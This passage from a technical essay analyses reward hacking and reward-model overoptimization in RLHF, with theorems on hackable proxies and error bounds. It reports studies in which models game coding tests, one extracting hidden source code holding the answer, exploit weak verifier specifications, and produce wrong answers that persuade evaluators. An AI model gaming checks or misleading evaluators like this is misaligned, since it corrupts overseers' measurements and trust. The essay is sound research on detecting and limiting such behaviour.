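The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that many training pipelines cut off long inputs. Building in flaws is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward model had no access to the passage. The study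 is good evidence that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so.

Before reinforcement learning, the evaluators in that comparison were already approving between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs, and the dispute doesn't affect these figures. A reward model that learned perfectly from these evaluators would approve the same wrong outputs.

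### When a proxy cannot be hacked

One might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the intended objective but still safe to maximize. Skalse and colleagues studied when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

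where *J* is the expected total reward. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

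That second proxy is safe only if the robot's choices are deterministic. Suppose it can also act at random. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A policy that cleans just the attic half the time, and nothing the other half, earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

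The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a non-constant proxy can be unhackable with respect to a non-constant true reward only if the two rank every policy identically. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because there is still room for such a step. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Language models fit these assumptions if we treat the prompt as the state and a whole output of limited length as the action.

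This is a very demanding standard. Suppose that three outputs are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. It ranks them perfectly, but it is hackable:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst or best output, with equal chances | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always the middle output | 2 | 1 |
| Always the best output | 3 | 3 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This makes the reward model hackable, because hackability covers every step that optimization could take. The 2016 condition covers only where optimization ends. A policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the best output, so this reward model isn't a wrong objective by that condition.

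Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, so their impossibility result doesn't cover a developer choosing between a few finished policies. Their conclusion that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" is well supported. Their further claim, that such rewards therefore cannot be safely optimized, doesn't follow without some account of which policies training is likely to reach.

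Laidlaw and colleagues offer a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, which rules out proxies that nobody would sensibly choose. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy:

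$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is much closer to the 2016 condition, with the reward model held fixed and the policy idealized. It is also more lenient than the definition of overoptimization, because the proxy doesn't count as hackable even if the optimal policy keeps only half of the peak improvement over the reference policy.

### Proxies that leave something out

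Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how bad outcomes can get when an objective omits something people care about. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one means less of another. A robot steadily increases a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

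If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can turn whatever is left of it into more of an attribute that the proxy includes. A second theorem gives the conditions for people to end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns. The result holds for any optimization method that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum.

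Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. Suppose that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can go below zero:

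| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises and then falls below its starting value, much like the gold reward in overoptimization. This example has no learning error. The loss is small only because the omitted attributes stop at zero.

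At the start, though, these two attributes were the best pair to put in the proxy. A small increase in revenue or engagement then reduced diversity or well-being very little. Past the best point, the losses from the same trade exceed the gains. So an objective can be a good guide for a while and still be wrong by the 2016 condition, which depends only on the end result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep benefiting if they regularly update the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast. To make these updates, people have to notice what the proxy leaves out.

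The theorem describes evaluators' approval better than it describes a typical reward model. It requires a proxy that ignores some attribute completely, but a reward model receives the whole output and usually responds at least weakly to most of its features. If evaluators can't tell in three minutes whether a quotation is genuine, however, their approval doesn't depend on whether it is. Genuineness is then an omitted attribute, and optimizing for approval will reduce it wherever it competes with persuasiveness.

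### Is every error an error of objective?

Someone might object that it doesn't matter which learner we idealize. The policy's training uses only the score *r*(*x*, *y*). If that score differs from what the designers want, the policy has the wrong objective, wherever the error came from.

However, the same argument applies to almost any learning system. The 2016 paper's factory-trained robot, which washes office pets with soap, learned by reducing its errors on factory data. Its designers wanted few errors in offices, so by this argument its objective was wrong too. A system that extrapolates badly from a hundred expensive evaluations was likewise optimizing a stand-in for the full evaluation. The first root cause would then include the other two, and developers could no longer use the classification to decide whether to rewrite the objective, obtain more evaluations or improve the training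 data. Amodei and colleagues come close to this position when they count costly supervision, "to a lesser extent", among the problems that arise from a wrong objective function.

The words "infinite data" distinguish the root causes only if they apply to everything learned from data, including *r*. This reading fits the 2016 definition, which refers to an objective the designer "specified". In RLHF, the designers specify who makes the comparisons, what question they answer and how the reward model learns from the results, but nobody specifies a score of 4 for a jumble of quotations. On this reading, the score of 4 comes from faulty learning, while asking people who can't detect an invented quotation makes the objective wrong.

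The objection is partly right. A better learner usually reduces the harm from faulty learning, but when the reward model is fixed and flawed, a better optimizer can increase the harm by finding more of the flaws. The label "faulty learning" hides this difference. Developers deciding how long to train the policy against a finished reward model should therefore treat that model as a wrong objective, but when deciding whether to collect more comparisons, they can treat the same errors as faulty learning.

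The gap between approval and what the designers want remains even if both learners are perfect, so it is the strongest candidate for a wrong objective. But this too assumes that the evaluators and the time they have stay fixed. The right answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. Some of the evaluators who approved a wrong answer after three minutes would probably have rejected it after an hour. In those cases the designers had a way to get the right evaluation, but it was too expensive to use throughout training. This fits the 2016 paper's definition of costly evaluation.

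## Costly evaluation as the reason a stand-in is used

Developers train a reward model because they can't afford to have people judge every output. If judgement cost nothing, they could train the policy on the judgement itself, so it is tempting to conclude that the cost is what really causes overoptimization. The argument has three premises:

1. If the true judgement were free, developers could apply it to every output that the policy produces in training.
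2. If they could do that, they wouldn't need a reward model.
3. If there were no reward model, the policy couldn't overoptimize one.

The third premise is true by definition, but it covers less than it seems. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall when they optimized for ROUGE, which isn't a learned reward model. To rule out overoptimization altogether, developers would have to use the true judgement as the reward, not just remove the reward model.

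The second premise holds in most cases. Developers with free judgements wouldn't need a reward model to average out the noise in individual people's choices, because they could ask many people about each output and average the answers themselves. Speed is a better reason to keep the model. A system that uses best-of-n while a user waits needs its scores within seconds, so a judgement that takes an hour is useless to it even if it is free. The premise therefore has to assume that judgements are fast as well as free.

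The first premise is the weakest, because human judgements can be wrong even when they are free. Even if the people who watched the simulated robot hand had watched every attempt, they would have approved the trick every time.

### An experiment with a free true judgement

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the true reward for any output. The task concerns access rules, such as rules for whether a software agent may use a tool. A set of rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, including the user's role and the destination. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all.

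The policy, a language model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. The program works out the right answer by finding the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features' values. The true reward is high if the explanation names the features in these sets and no others.

When the team trained the policy on this reward for 150 steps, its average score on new sets of rules rose from 0.731 to 0.871 over two runs. They also trained the policy on a stand-in that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. This check does not penalize extra features, so the policy padded its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features where three were enough. In the first of two runs, the stand-in's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

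The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. When the team repeated the comparison with different software, models and settings, the policy trained on the stand-in did worse than the one trained on the true reward in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the shortfall was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

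The gain from training on the true reward supports the argument from free evaluation. But the program also computed the true reward for every output in the other runs, and the stand-in still did harm because the policy wasn't trained on that reward. So the cost of evaluation can explain why developers adopt a stand-in, but not why the stand-in fails. Stand-ins also don't always fail. In one run, Arunkumar and colleagues had a language model identify the features that each explanation named, and the policy trained on the results reached a true score of 0.865, about as high as with training on the exact reward.

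### Price and ability

Evaluation can be costly for two reasons. The first is the labour each judgement requires. If training produces a million outputs and a careful judgement takes five minutes, judging them all would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. A richer developer could hire more people and finish proportionally sooner.

The second limit is that evaluators can't judge some outputs well at any affordable price. If a policy gives advice about saving for retirement, the best evidence of whether the advice was good may not arrive for thirty years. If it writes a proof that only a few specialists can follow, hiring a thousand more labellers won't help.

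The 2016 definition of costly evaluation covers only the first kind, because it assumes that a correct evaluation exists. The designers have no such evaluation if no available evaluator can tell a good output from a bad one.

As policies improve, evaluation that was once only time-consuming can exceed the reviewer's ability. The Qwen Team (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that for coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, producing a complex candidate solution is no longer difficult and checking it reliably has become the harder problem. A reviewer who could check a ten-line function in a minute may need days for a large program, and may still miss its faults.

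### Overlap in the 2016 paper

Amodei and colleagues expected resource-intensive evaluation to make other kinds of accident worse. Signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, don't perfectly track what the designers care about, and they write that this divergence "exacerbates problems like unintended side effects" and reward hacking. Under a detailed inspection, a cleaning robot might be penalized for breaking a vase or caught hiding the mess, but a check for visible dirt would miss both. Side effects and reward hacking are the paper's two examples of a wrong objective, so by its own account designers can end up with a wrong objective because evaluation takes too many resources.

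The paper has other overlaps of this kind. In discussing reward hacking, it warns that a policy may be able to hack a learned reward function that gives pathologically high values along even one dimension. This describes overoptimization well, but it appears under wrong objectives although the fault comes from learning. In discussing safe exploration, which belongs to faulty learning, the paper considers asking a person to approve risky actions in advance. It notes that there may be too many actions for a person to check, or too little time to check them, which is again the problem of costly evaluation.

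"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers semi-supervised reinforcement learning as its main proposal for handling costly evaluation. The system acts in many episodes but sees its reward in only a small fraction of them, and we still judge it by its reward over all of them. The episodes with a visible reward may be a random sample, or the system may request the reward where it would learn most from it, which is called active learning. A simple system would ignore the episodes without a visible reward and learn very slowly. The challenge is to use those episodes to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible.

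A system that rarely sees its true reward has to find easily checked signals that predict it and learn when they are reliable. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward comes from a detailed inspection, which is rare. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the inspection quite well, and that visible dirt is a less accurate guide but even easier to check. Amodei and colleagues think this arrangement would also encourage honesty. Hiding a mess under the rug would improve the easily checked signals but not the true reward, so the robot would gain nothing by it.

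The first method in the 2016 proposal is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions for the unlabelled episodes. This is very close to RLHF, so the standard remedy for costly evaluation also makes overoptimization possible. But the proposal includes two safeguards that ordinary RLHF leaves out. It gives predicted rewards less weight than known ones, depending on how uncertain the predictions are, and the system continues to receive some true rewards as it learns.

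If people supply the true reward for only a few outputs, they will probably catch a flaw in the reward model late. Suppose that they judge a random 1% of outputs, and that one output in a thousand exploits an error in the reward model. Over 10,000 outputs, about ten would exploit the error, and there is a 90% chance that people would see none of them. If training then made the exploit appear in half of all outputs, people would almost certainly see it within the next thousand. Active learning, which selects the outputs the system is uncertain about for people to judge, could do better, but only if the system were uncertain about the outputs that exploit the error. A reward model can be confidently wrong about outputs unlike its training data.

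### How much improvement scarce comparisons can support

Developers usually pay for a limited number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the possible gain depends on that number, but Aouad and colleagues later derived one using a simplified model of the problem.

In their model, there is a large stock of possible outputs, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability *p*, which is a rough measure of how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another. The developers have *M* comparisons, and they chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up. The reference policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so the outputs it picks have an average reward of μ. The new policy can use the comparisons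 in any way it likes, but it can move at most *K* nats from the reference policy. Its gain over the reference policy, Δ, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof finds one limit from the divergence budget and another from the data. For the first, a standard inequality restricts how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by *K* nats. Since the reference policy's rewards have a normal spread, the inequality gives, for any positive number *t*,

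$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

For the second limit, we count the outputs that the developers know anything about. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs, and on average at most 2*pM* of these suit the prompt. Any other output has an expected reward of μ, because the comparisons contain no information about it. So even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared output could do no better than pick the best suitable one, or fall back on an unknown output if all of them were below average. The expected gain from this choice satisfies

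$$\Delta \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This expression has the same form as the previous one, with ln(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*, so its minimum is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). Both limits apply to the policy, so the lower one is the effective limit.

The logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Take *p* = 0.01 and *M* = 100,000:

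$$\ln(1 + 2 \times 0.01 \times 100{,}000) = \ln 2{,}001 \approx 7.6 \text{ nats}, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{2 \times 7.6} \approx 3.9\sigma$$

When the divergence budget is below 7.6 nats, it limits the gain more tightly than the number of comparisons does. Above 7.6 nats, further divergence can't raise the limit, and the developers need more comparisons. Doubling the comparisons to 200,000 raises the limit only to about 4.1σ. A gain of 5σ would require at least 13 million, more than 130 times the original number.

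These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit by taking about √(2*M*) outputs, comparing every pair, and choosing the best suitable one. The gain from this method approaches σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(*p*√(2*M*))}) when *K* and ln(*p*√(2*M*)) are both very large. In the example, *p*√(2*M*) is only 4.5, which is too small for the formula to apply, and even if it did apply, it would give only 1.7σ. They also state that the upper and lower limits are within a factor of √2 of each other, but this is true only for much larger datasets.

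The cost of evaluation limits the gain in this model, but it doesn't make the gold reward fall. In the proof, the proxy gives each output its expected gold reward given the comparisons. An output that nobody compared gets the average score, μ, so optimizing the proxy doesn't steer the policy toward it. Any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward, so a bigger divergence budget can never lower the gold reward of the best policy. Aouad and colleagues warn that exceeding the useful budget risks overoptimization, but that risk comes from proxies that score unfamiliar outputs too highly, which their ideal proxy never does on average. The 2016 paper's phrase "bad extrapolations from limited samples" therefore combines two faults. Limited samples alone can explain why improvement stops, but the decline also requires bad extrapolation, which is a fault in learning.

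The team tested the formula with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and the smaller Qwen3 proxies. They formed 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons (*M*), and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached in best-of-n on 128 new prompts. With noise-free labels, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(ln *M*) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

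When the team added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the figure fell to around 95 or 96%. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The constants *a* and *b* were free, so the test didn't check the predicted size of the gain. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, always 300 comparisons at a time, so part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

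The formula covers the cost of judgements, not the ability of evaluators. Noise in the labels leaves the upper limit unchanged, because the choices still depend on the gold reward. But if evaluators systematically prefer persuasive wrong answers, more comparisons will only bring the policy closer to what they prefer.

### Gaming tests that cost almost nothing

Coding looks like a counterexample to the argument from free evaluation. Developers can run a program's tests in seconds, as often as they like, but language models still find ways to pass the tests without doing the task.

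*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in two sets of coding tasks to conflict with the written description. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed must have violated it. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects, when one test had the wrong expected result. It passed 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of change.

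On a version of the short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty tests. Hiding the tests brought the rate of gaming on the SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but also reduced the models' success on the original, possible tasks. A model can't succeed honestly on the impossible tasks, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models would game ordinary tests.

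Newer evidence comes from tasks that models could solve honestly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

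METR uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how the team treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

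METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR also cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

Both studies show that models game stand-in scores, but they tested finished models, so they don't show a score rising in training while quality falls. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a closer case. The reward came from a formal verifier, a program that checks by mathematical proof whether code meets a written specification. During training, the model's outputs quickly became short and repetitive. In one task, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a trivial program could satisfy it. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model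 could earn full reward by calling it.

### Whether cheap tests are stand-ins too

Someone who accepts the argument from free evaluation can reply that the tests in these examples are cheap because they replace a more expensive judgement. The developers want to know whether a program does its job on all the inputs it will receive, without breaking anything else. An experienced engineer might need a day to find out. The developers run tests because they can't pay for that day thousands of times, just as they use a reward model because they can't pay for enough human judgements.

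METR's figures fit this reply well. The tests recorded with almost no effort whether the model had passed, but couldn't determine whether it had passed legitimately. That took a further judgement, and the estimated time horizon changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR used that judgement. The Qwen Team make a similar point. They argue that a check needs scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and that the central difficulty is achieving all three at once. A test suite is easy to run at scale, but it may not capture the whole task or withstand a model that looks for gaps.

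Evaluation can also take a lot of work because good tests are hard to write, even if they are easy to run. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming as the difference between a program's pass rates on tests that the coding agent can use and on tests that it never sees. Its 30 tasks range from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines of code. The hidden tests take no more effort to run than the visible ones, but somebody has to write them, and a kernel can go wrong in far more ways than a parser. Similarly, in the formal-verification study, a person could have seen in a moment that the specification "not negative" was too weak, but would have had to read the specification for every task.

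The reply is less convincing if we apply it to everything. Almost any wrong objective will look like a stand-in for a better judgement that someone could have made with more time. The designer who forgot about the vase would have thought of it after a long enough review. If that counts as costly evaluation, the second root includes the first. The weak specification, for example, is a wrong objective by the 2016 test, since a perfect learner with infinite data could still satisfy it with a useless program. The effort of checking specifications may explain how it got into the training data, but it doesn't change what the verifier rewards.

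So the reply should apply only where the developers can say what the better judgement is and how they would obtain it. The reading task of Wen and colleagues meets this condition, because groups of readers without a time limit had already supplied the right answers. Some coding tasks may not meet it. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, used nine language-model judges from three model families to look for cheating. The judges flagged between 20 and 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the models had looked up the original source code, but they disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks. Human experts might agree more often, but they would cost much more. If they didn't agree more often, the developers would have no correct evaluation to use, and the failure wouldn't fit the 2016 definition of costly evaluation.

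## Distribution shift caused by the optimizer

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is trained in a factory and then meets pets in an office. The pets would be there whatever the robot had learned, so its designers could have collected data in the office first. In reward-model overoptimization, the outputs move away from those that people compared even when the prompts stay the same, because training rewards the policy for moving them.

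The mistake also happens in a different component. The robot that acts in the office is also what misjudges the pets, whereas in RLHF the policy acts and a separate reward model misjudges the result. The robot's failure more closely resembles a modern one called goal misgeneralization, where the acting policy is also the component that errs. In goal misgeneralization, a policy trained on a correct reward learns a different goal that earned about the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training allows this even when the policy is close to optimal, and that the difference shows once the system meets situations where the two goals require different behavior.

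A reward model can face shift from new prompts and from changes in the policy at the same time. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the total shift by the product of two factors. The first measures how far the prompts in use differ from those in the comparison data, and the second measures how far the policy has moved from the one whose outputs people compared. A new group of users raises the prompt factor, while further training on the same prompts raises only the policy factor.

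### Movement towards the reward model's errors

The policy's movement is also selective. The policy that exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If we write the score as the true reward plus an error, *r* = *r*\* + *e*, the factor splits in two:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{e(x,y)/\beta}$$

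So training favours an output for being good and, just as strongly, for being overrated. Suppose two outputs are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one by a point. With β = 1, the overrated output ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.1, which Stiennon and colleagues used, about 22,000 times as likely. Real training runs stop well before this optimum, but they move towards it. A change of environment has no such bias, since the robot's errors about pets don't make an office more likely to have them.

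*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that developers train the reward model on the reference policy's outputs, but it needs to be accurate on an exponentially reweighted distribution of those outputs. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify errors in a learned reward.

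### How far best-of-n can amplify an error

For best-of-n, we can put a simple limit on the amplification. Suppose that the reference policy produces some output *y* with probability *p*. Best-of-n can return *y* only if *y* is among the *n* draws, so

$$\pi_n(y) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

No output becomes more than *n* times likelier than it was. (*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the middle expression to bound the KL divergence.) Multiplying both sides by the size of the reward model's error on each output and adding up gives

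$$\sum_y \pi_n(y)\,|e(y)| \;\le\; n \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,|e(y)|$$

The average error can therefore grow by a factor of at most *n*. If it is 0.02 on the reference policy's outputs, it is at most 0.32 when *n* = 16.

The error can come close to this limit. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about 98% of outputs and overrates the other 2% by one point, which puts them at the top of its ranking. The average error on ordinary outputs is 0.02. Best-of-16 returns an overrated output whenever at least one of its 16 samples is overrated, which happens 28% of the time, so the average error rises to 0.28. If the reward model instead underrated the same 2% by one point and ranked them last, best-of-16 would almost never return one, and the average error would fall to almost zero. Developers can't use the average error on ordinary outputs to distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.02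 in both.

Held-out accuracy has the same weakness, because it weights each mistake by how often it comes up under the reference policy, while the optimizer selects for mistakes that raise the score. Suppose the overrated 2% are in fact the worst outputs, and the reward model gets every other comparison right. A random pair contains one bad output and one ordinary output about 4% of the time, so the reward model scores 96% on held-out comparisons, far above the 70% or so that real reward models reach against human choices. Yet best-of-100 would return one of the worst outputs 87% of the time.

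The limit soon stops being useful as *n* grows. If no error can exceed 1 and the average error is 0.02, the limit gives no guarantee from *n* = 50 onwards, and Gao and colleagues used values of *n* up to 60,000.

### Coverage

Reinforcement learning has no *n* to limit how much likelier an output can become, so theorists work with coverage, which is how well the data represent the outputs that a policy produces. Tang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, *C*. To compute *C*, we take the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, square the ratios, average them over the old distribution, and take the square root. They prove that

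$$\big|\text{average proxy reward} - \text{average true reward}\big| \;\le\; C \times \text{RMS error}$$

where the RMS error is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution. The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy never produces an output that the data-collecting policy could not have produced. *C* equals 1 if the policy hasn't moved, and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare.

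The divergence bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply that *C* is at most √(*n*²/(2*n* − 1)) for best-of-n, or about 2.9 for *n* = 16. This is much smaller than 16, but it multiplies the RMS error, which is larger than the average error when a few outputs have big errors. In the example with the overrated 2%, the RMS error is 0.14 and the limit is 0.41, which is looser than 0.32. The same average error is much less dangerous when it is spread evenly. If the reward model were wrong by 0.02 on every output, the limit would be only 0.06.

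A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy can stop doing so once a policy is optimized for it. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy that maximizes average speed makes the self-driving cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars stuck behind them never complete their journeys.

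To see how much a correlation of *ρ* guarantees, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then *ρ* times the true reward plus √(1 − *ρ*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimization can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², where χ², the chi-squared divergence, equals *C*² − 1. In the worst case the remainder rises by the full amount, which leaves

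$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. Best-of-64 raises the proxy by about 2.3, but χ² is so much larger that the formula allows a true loss of up to about 1.3 standard deviations. The correlation is the same in both cases because it describes only the reference policy's outputs.

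These are worst cases, and a policy may do much better than its guarantee. But the RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies* did find a large drop in performance. The proxy correlated with a larger reward model on the reference policy's outputs, yet optimizing the proxy without any penalty cut the average score given by the larger model from 16.4 to 9.2.

### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

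The guarantees above depend on χ² rather than on the KL divergence that developers usually penalize. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much this difference can matter. The paper models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

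Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a billion. A policy could produce such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the policy instead produced errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand, the average would rise by at least 10 and the divergence would fall to 0.0024 nats. Going further into the tail can make the average proxy reward arbitrarily high and the KL divergence arbitrarily small, while the true reward stays about the same. The chi-squared divergence is much larger, about 1,000 in the first case and 10 million in the second, because it squares the ratio of probabilities where the KL divergence takes a logarithm.

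The trick fails when errors are normally distributed. An error above 1,000 standard deviations is then so rare that producing one even a thousandth of the time would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

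The theorem on heavy tails shows that harmful policies with a tiny divergence from the reference policy exist, but not that training finds them. The team found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. An automated search found some high-scoring strings of text, but a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the reference policy and gain only about 0.02 points.

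If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails because outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Pessimistic optimization

If the danger comes from rare outputs with unreliable scores, one precaution is to discount high scores where there is little data. This approach, called pessimism, comes from research on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse it for systems that choose among sampled outputs.

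They measure success by regret, which is how far a method falls short of some better policy that we would like to match. They first show that if *C* is the coverage coefficient of that better policy and the reward model has an RMS error of ε on the reference policy's outputs, then in some cases every method has a regret of at least *C*ε/4. Suppose that good answers make up one in 16 of the reference policy's outputs, and that the better policy gives only good answers. Then *C* is 4, and with ε = 0.05 the unavoidable regret is 0.05. If good answers are one in 400, *C* is 20 and the unavoidable regret is 0.25. A better optimizer can't remove this loss, because the reward model's data contain too little information about the outputs that matter.

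Best-of-*n* does worse than this limit. One part of its regret shrinks as *n* grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good output, but another part can grow in proportion to ε√*n*. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth does occur in some cases, however small ε is, so a low average error does not ensure low regret. Even with the ideal *n*, the regret can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, which is roughly ten times as large when ε = 0.001.

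Their pessimistic method uses a χ² penalty. It still draws from the reference policy, but it aims for the distribution

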